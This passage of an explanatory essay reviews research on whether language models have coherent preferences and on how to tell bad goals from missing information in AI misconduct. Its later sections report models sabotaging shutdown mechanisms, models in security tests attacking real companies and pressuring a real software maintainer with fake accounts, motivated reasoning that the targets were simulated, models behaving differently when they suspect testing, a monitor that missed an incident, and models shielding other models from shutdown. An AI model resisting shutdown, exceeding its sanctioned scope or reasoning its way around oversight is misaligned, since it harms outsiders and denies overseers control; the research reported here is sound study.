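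In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than uniform noise could explain. They found significant violations even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

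This objection applies only partly to the scale in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the noise differ from one outcome to another. A scale on which the value of writing a poem varied widely while the other two values stayed fixed could roughly reproduce the percentages in the example. But no such scale could reproduce the cycle involving the athlete, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

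Chawla and colleagues then fitted each model's answers with a mixture of up to five rankings. They also allowed for some random answers, because models sometimes say they are picking at random. In most cases, this mixture predicted comparisons left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking. The improvement was greatest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for everything except jokes, where it needed about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the moral dilemmas, but that figure is uncertain because the method is less reliable with five rankings than with four. The human answers to the same dilemmas also needed two or three rankings. The most common one favored children and pregnant women, and another favored doctors and executives.

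A mixture of rankings looks like the incomparability of an agent whose several utility functions disagree. It is not indifference, because each ranking puts one option above the other. We could then treat a comparison as settled only if all of the model's rankings agree.

However, this interpretation makes no sense for the factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver's population is a matter of fact, so this inconsistency was factual confusion, even though the statistical pattern was the same as for a conflict of values. A researcher could distinguish the two by supplying the relevant facts and checking whether the rankings merged.

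Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons at once could produce similar data, and that nobody has checked their rankings against other evidence, such as the models' written reasoning. Their results are strong evidence against a single ranking with uniform noise, but weaker evidence for any particular set of rankings.

### Answering "equal" or "depends"

Researchers can also let the model decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Gap*, which compares the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, it put first. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which such values conflict. They ranked 16 values by each method and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect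 agreement and 0 none.

When the models had to choose every time, agreement varied widely. The researchers then let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and ignored those answers when ranking the values. Agreement rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Apparently, many of the forced answers about abstract values had reflected preferences too weak to predict anything, and discarding them left the comparisons where the model's preferences were firmer.

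When the models could decline to choose in the dilemmas too, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them. They declined so often that the remaining choices were too few to produce a reliable ranking, so the low agreement doesn't show that they acted against their stated values.

The share of "equal" and "depends" answers to the abstract questions ranged from 48 to 100 per cent, so forced choices had been hiding many answers of this kind. But Mahajan and colleagues combine two answers that mean different things. "Equal" reports indifference, while "depends" can reflect a lack of information about the case. A sensible person asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy might answer "depends" because the question leaves out whose secret it is and what harm the truth would do. Neither answer clearly expresses incomparability, which would need a third one, such as "I know enough,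 but I can't rank them".

The dilemmas fill in many of the details, so a model that still answers "depends" may be unable to compare the values. It may also have learned in training to avoid taking sides. To check whether it still lacks information, a researcher could ask the model which fact would settle the matter, then supply that fact.

### Failing to notice that a comparison is undetermined

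An answer of "depends" is informative only if the model can detect when it lacks information. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B lists of other agents' preferences and asked questions about them. The lists determined the answers to some questions but not to others.

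Suppose someone ranks apples above oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above plums. This ranking doesn't tell us whether she would rather have an apple and a plum or an orange and a pear. All four models nearly always answered such questions anyway, by choosing the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item. They did so even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20, and they seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. Across several types of question, they were much less accurate when the correct response was that there wasn't enough information to tell, and in some cases they almost never gave that response.

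Adding "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of possible answers often helped, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer for some questions that did provide enough information. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made a similar mistake without any prompting. When they had to link several stated comparisons to reach an answer, they sometimes stopped too early and concluded that two items were incomparable.

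These questions test reasoning about somebody else's ranking, so they don't measure the models' own preferences. But they show that we can't take "A" as a sign that the question had an answer, or "not enough information" as a sign that it had none.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem when models estimate another person's preferences in monetary terms. If a model estimates that someone would pay £20 for a jacket and £15 for a hat, it should also estimate that she would be indifferent between keeping the jacket and swapping it for the hat plus £5. The models' estimates were so inconsistent in this way that no single utility function could represent them faithfully. A program that fits a utility function to such estimates and shops for her may act on preferences she doesn't have.

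### Stability under rewording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini stayed similar when they presented the questions differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the option labels and inserted long passages of software code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

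Other researchers have found much less stability. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats a 2025 experiment in which the reasoning model o1-mini seemed far more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. The original question always offered "Yes or No" in that order, asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") and referred to famous dilemmas by name without describing them. With a reworded question, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time, like the reasoning models, so the apparent difference in values had come from the wording.

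Buchanan and Foster put their investment questions in three wordings. For Gemma 4, the estimate of *r* stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 (8B), it was 0.0091 in the original wording, 0.0058 in a more neutral one, and 0.0002 in a compact version that listed only the figures. By the last estimate, the model is almost indifferent to risk. The spread across Llama's three estimates is much wider than the roughly fourfold difference between the twelve models in the original wording. Asking models to reason before answering made order effects larger in all four models tested this way, and reversed the effect's direction in one of them.

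These findings are compatible with the strong correlations in *Utility Engineering*. A list that runs from kayaks to asteroid strikes contains many large differences in value, which can keep two sets of utilities highly correlated even if a new wording reverses all the close comparisons. A researcher who wants to know how a model ranks two similar outcomes should therefore reword that question rather than rely on a correlation across the whole list.

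### Tasks that the model has to carry out

A model's answer to a hypothetical choice has no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to share preferences for technical work over work in real estate, for explaining a concept over giving relationship advice, and for well-written requests over badly written ones. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues also report a preference for leisure, which they say training objectives don't explain.

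These choices are better evidence than answers about imaginary outcomes, but they still leave open whether a model is copying human tastes or trying to please the user.

The design of *Social Priors* (2026) could help separate these explanations. It uses the same kind of forced choice, with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, and reads the model's choice from its token probabilities with the options in both orders. Each task comes in several versions that differ only in who benefits: a user needs the result, a third party will use it, nobody will read it, or the model does it for its own interest. A model that only wanted to please users should stop preferring creative tasks when no user benefits.

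Researchers can also give a model a known preference and check whether they can recover it. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models played games as characters with preferences chosen by the researchers. Estimating both the character's preferences and the model's decision errors gave the best predictions of new choices. Predictions were worse when the researchers assumed the intended preferences or ignored the errors. The models were therefore not simply pursuing the assigned goals with some noise, although better predictions don't prove that the estimated preferences are the real ones.

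A preference should also affect how hard an agent works for something. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests this by measuring how a model ranks outcomes, then making one of its preferred outcomes depend on how well it does a writing task. The models had coherent rankings, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not improve their work. Like a person who does no better work for a prize she claims to want, the models might already have been doing their best, or might not have believed the offer. If neither is true, the rankings predict how the models will answer when asked to compare outcomes, but not what they will work to bring about.

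## Telling a bad goal from missing information in AI misconduct

When an AI system does something harmful, investigators face the same problem as the observer of the red box. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the customer records. The server log would look the same whether the agent wanted the records gone, thought its instructions allowed the deletion, mistook the records for a test copy, or wanted to free up space and didn't care what was lost.

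The company can restore the records and run the task again with one thing changed:

| Why the agent deleted the records | If told not to delete customer records | If told that the records are live | If given a bigger disk, so that it needn't delete anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted them gone | May still delete them | May still delete them | Still deletes them |
| It thought its instructions allowed it | Stops | May still delete them | Stops |
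| It thought they were a test copy | May still delete them | Stops | Stops |
| It wanted space and didn't care what was lost | May still delete them | May still delete them | Stops |

Suppose an agent deletes records, apparently to free disk space. Ordering it to keep them, or telling it that they are still in use, gives it information it may have lacked. A bigger disk removes its reason to delete anything, so if it still deletes the records, it probably wants them gone as an end in itself.

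The word "may" appears often in the table because an agent can have several motives. An agent that wants the records gone may want even more to obey, in which case a clear order will stop it even though it still wants them gone. If an agent stops when it learns a fact, its earlier ignorance is a good explanation of what it did, but not the only one.

### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked models to solve simple maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade tried increasingly strong instructions to allow the shutdown, the strongest of which said that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording made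 OpenAI's reasoning models resist less often, but some still did.

Palisade's researchers then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, releasing the results as *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) and later publishing them as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, one model did so in up to 97 per cent of trials. But the models differed greatly, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

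Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They suspected that the models didn't know whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. They ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times in each condition:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
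| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. (A thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.)

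The last row serves the same purpose as the bigger disk. A model that valued its own survival should resist being shut down after the problems as well as during them, but no model resisted the later shutdown. Gemini's written reasoning also fits this explanation. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. So the 93 per cent of runs without a warning in which Gemini failed to comply were not all sabotage. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer instructions in their own version of the experiment, those instructions worked less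 well than their own, as Palisade had found. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's wording also told the model to keep asking for problems, because it sometimes took doing nothing to be the way to accept a shutdown.

Ambiguity can't explain every case, though. A student told before an exam to put her pen down at the bell, even if she hasn't finished, knows what to do when it rings. Palisade's strongest instruction was at least as clear, so a model that resisted anyway had probably not misread it. More likely, its tendency to finish the task outweighed its tendency to obey, which is a fault, but a different one from wanting to survive.

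A commenter on the Google DeepMind post thought it missed the point. Staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to resist shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed that reasoning, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the post's authors replied that the experiment shows only a narrow version of this, in which a model works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task it has just received, and provides no evidence of a general tendency, acquired in training, to stay switched on. Both may be right, since the commenter was worried about more capable models and the author was describing this experiment. To look for the general tendency, researchers would have to make shutdown conflict with a goal the model acquired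 in training, not with an instruction they can rewrite.

### Models that attacked real systems

In 2026, several developers reported that their models had entered real systems during security tests in which a model has to break into a practice network and find hidden data. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. Anthropic's models, for example, had internet access by accident, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had deliberately allowed it.

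Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models attacked outsiders after being wrongly told they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic had said the models apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude *said* it believed. By then, its researchers had replayed parts of the runs with altered information, and three of the models responded quite differently.

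Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. We would expect this from an agent that had misread its instructions, although the model was reckless not to check.

An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into several systems before recognising a real company's name and stopping. When researchers replayed the run from that point, it stopped only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when they made the company look fictitious. Its false belief therefore explains much of its behaviour,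 as does the lack of an acceptable way to give up. The model's original target had gone offline, and when researchers offered a way to end the exercise at that point without penalty, the model always accepted.

Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic replayed the moment just before it committed to this plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it took out-of-bounds actions about 45 per cent of the time either way. It abandoned its original route only when told bluntly that the site was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. That search suggests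 it preferred to avoid real targets, but only when it could not doubt that they were real.

### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person

AISI's incident also involved Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the institute ran 122 tests on seven models in July and found unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests. Nine of those ten were among the 43 tests of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. In August, the institute still didn't know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted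 in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). When a task becomes too long for a model to process at once, the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person, that the maintainer was not part of the exercise, and that the attack would have real consequences. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

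After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25. The order therefore had a large effect, whereas the facts that justified the order had none that the researchers could detect. (Twenty-five replays can't rule out a small effect. If the true chance of stopping were 11 per cent, the model would still attack in all of them about once in 20 experiments.)

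Caring only about solving the exercise doesn't by itself explain Mythos 5's attack. According to one of the 16 clarifications, nothing in the practice network used the maintainer's software, so the attack wouldn't help. An agent that cared only about the exercise, and believed this, should have tried something else. Either Mythos 5 didn't believe the clarification, or it was carrying on with a plan because it had already started.

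Anthropic found evidence of such momentum in its own incident. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between reading the reminder and reaching the harmful step:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This may also explain why a plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays but not in AISI's. Anthropic placed its statement in the latest output, before the model had committed to its plan. AISI's clarifications were in a long summary that also listed the next steps of the attack, and the model could work for up to 50 turns after reading it. Nobody has tested this explanation by putting AISI's clarifications in the latest message. If it is right, an observer has to consider whether, when and where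 an agent received a fact.

Other models also acted against their own stated judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But the finding depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

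### Beliefs that suit the plan

Methods for separating beliefs from preferences usually assume that an agent's beliefs depend on evidence and not on what the agent wants. Ann thinks the apple is in the red box because of what she has seen. If she thought so because she had already decided to take the red box, showing her more evidence would be a poor way to find out what she wants.

Mythos 5 seems to have formed some of its beliefs like this. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence after only 1 per cent of its actions. It could recognise signs of a real system, but rarely did so while carrying out its plan.

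Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many projects run by people contain one. Another was that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. The researchers found no bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, and Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. Yet another model that reviewed the new evidence judged that it suggested a real maintainer in 18 of 25 replays and a simulated one in only one.

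The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic examined its own training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during training but didn't become more common over time.

Even if we accept what Mythos 5 said about its beliefs, they don't fully excuse it. At one point in a replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. Suppose that solving the exercise is worth 1 to an agent and harming a stranger is worth −*h*. Going ahead is then worth

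1 − 0.05 × *h*,

which is positive only if *h* is less than 20. An agent that goes ahead on this basis doesn't care very much about harming strangers. When a researcher asked why it was proceeding, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent, without any new evidence. At 1 per cent, going ahead is worthwhile for any *h* below 100, so the same action now looks compatible with caring five times as much. (The model also said that the step it was taking was not itself the harmful one.) Across many such exchanges, it responded by asserting that its environment was certainly simulated 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or did less in only 7 per cent.

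An agent that cared about strangers would also have wanted to find out whether they were real, as Dev would pay to look inside the boxes. The research model at least ran tests before it attacked anyone, though it misread the results. Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test once it was online.

### Whether the model believed what it was told

A model may not believe a fact it is told. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, which was false, and people who build security exercises often plant misleading clues. A model that has worked on many such exercises has some reason for doubt when it is told that a target is real.

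Researchers can ask the model what it believes, but its answers may depend on how they ask. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told that no operator would read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Researchers also looked for doubts in the model's internal activity and found signs that it had represented some systems as real while writing that they were simulated. The methods are error-prone, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

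The replays have a further problem, because they really were simulated. A model that realises this may attack only because it knows that nobody can get hurt, in which case the replays exaggerate how dangerous it is. But a model may also realise that researchers are testing its conduct, and behave well for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they tested eight models in 100 other simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and why it usually held back when it didn't:

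| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
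| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure may be weak evidence of what it would do to a real person. It still broke the rules of the exercise.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models had better values or were better at spotting tests.

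A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. It might attack if someone removed the obstacles, whereas a model that held back because the attack was wrong should still hold back.

### Attributing goals too readily or too reluctantly

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that other researchers are too quick to see goals in AI behaviour. They compare research on "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they fear that people who study AI scheming will repeat these mistakes.

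Their warning applies to a study that Fortune (2026) describes, in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". But the models could also be repeating a pattern from human writing, in which people often protect one another. It would be sensible to check whether the behaviour disappears when the instructions clearly permit the shutdown, as it did in Google DeepMind's experiment, before calling it solidarity.

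Observers can also go wrong when they generalise from a real finding. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but asks whether this shows that future models will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results give some reason for doubt, since small changes in the instructions made such a large difference. But this sensitivity also means that a developer can't be sure a model that behaved well in testing will do so under untested instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe this as a risk of accidents, which can be serious.

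The opposite mistake is to accept an innocent explanation because the model gives one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. OpenAI has reported that models expressed this belief in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, where they were doing real work. Investigators who dismissed every case in which a model wrote that nothing was real would have dismissed the attack on the maintainer.

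Automated monitors can make this mistake too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

The monitor was generous to Mythos 5, but it was not applying Lewis's kind of charity, which ties beliefs to evidence. Most of Mythos 5's evidence indicated that the internet was real, so charity can't excuse both its reasoning and its values. If the model reasoned soundly, it knew it might harm people and went ahead, and if it had decent values, it reasoned very badly. The replays suggest that both were at fault, since the model misread its evidence and also went ahead in situations where it could say that the harm would be real.
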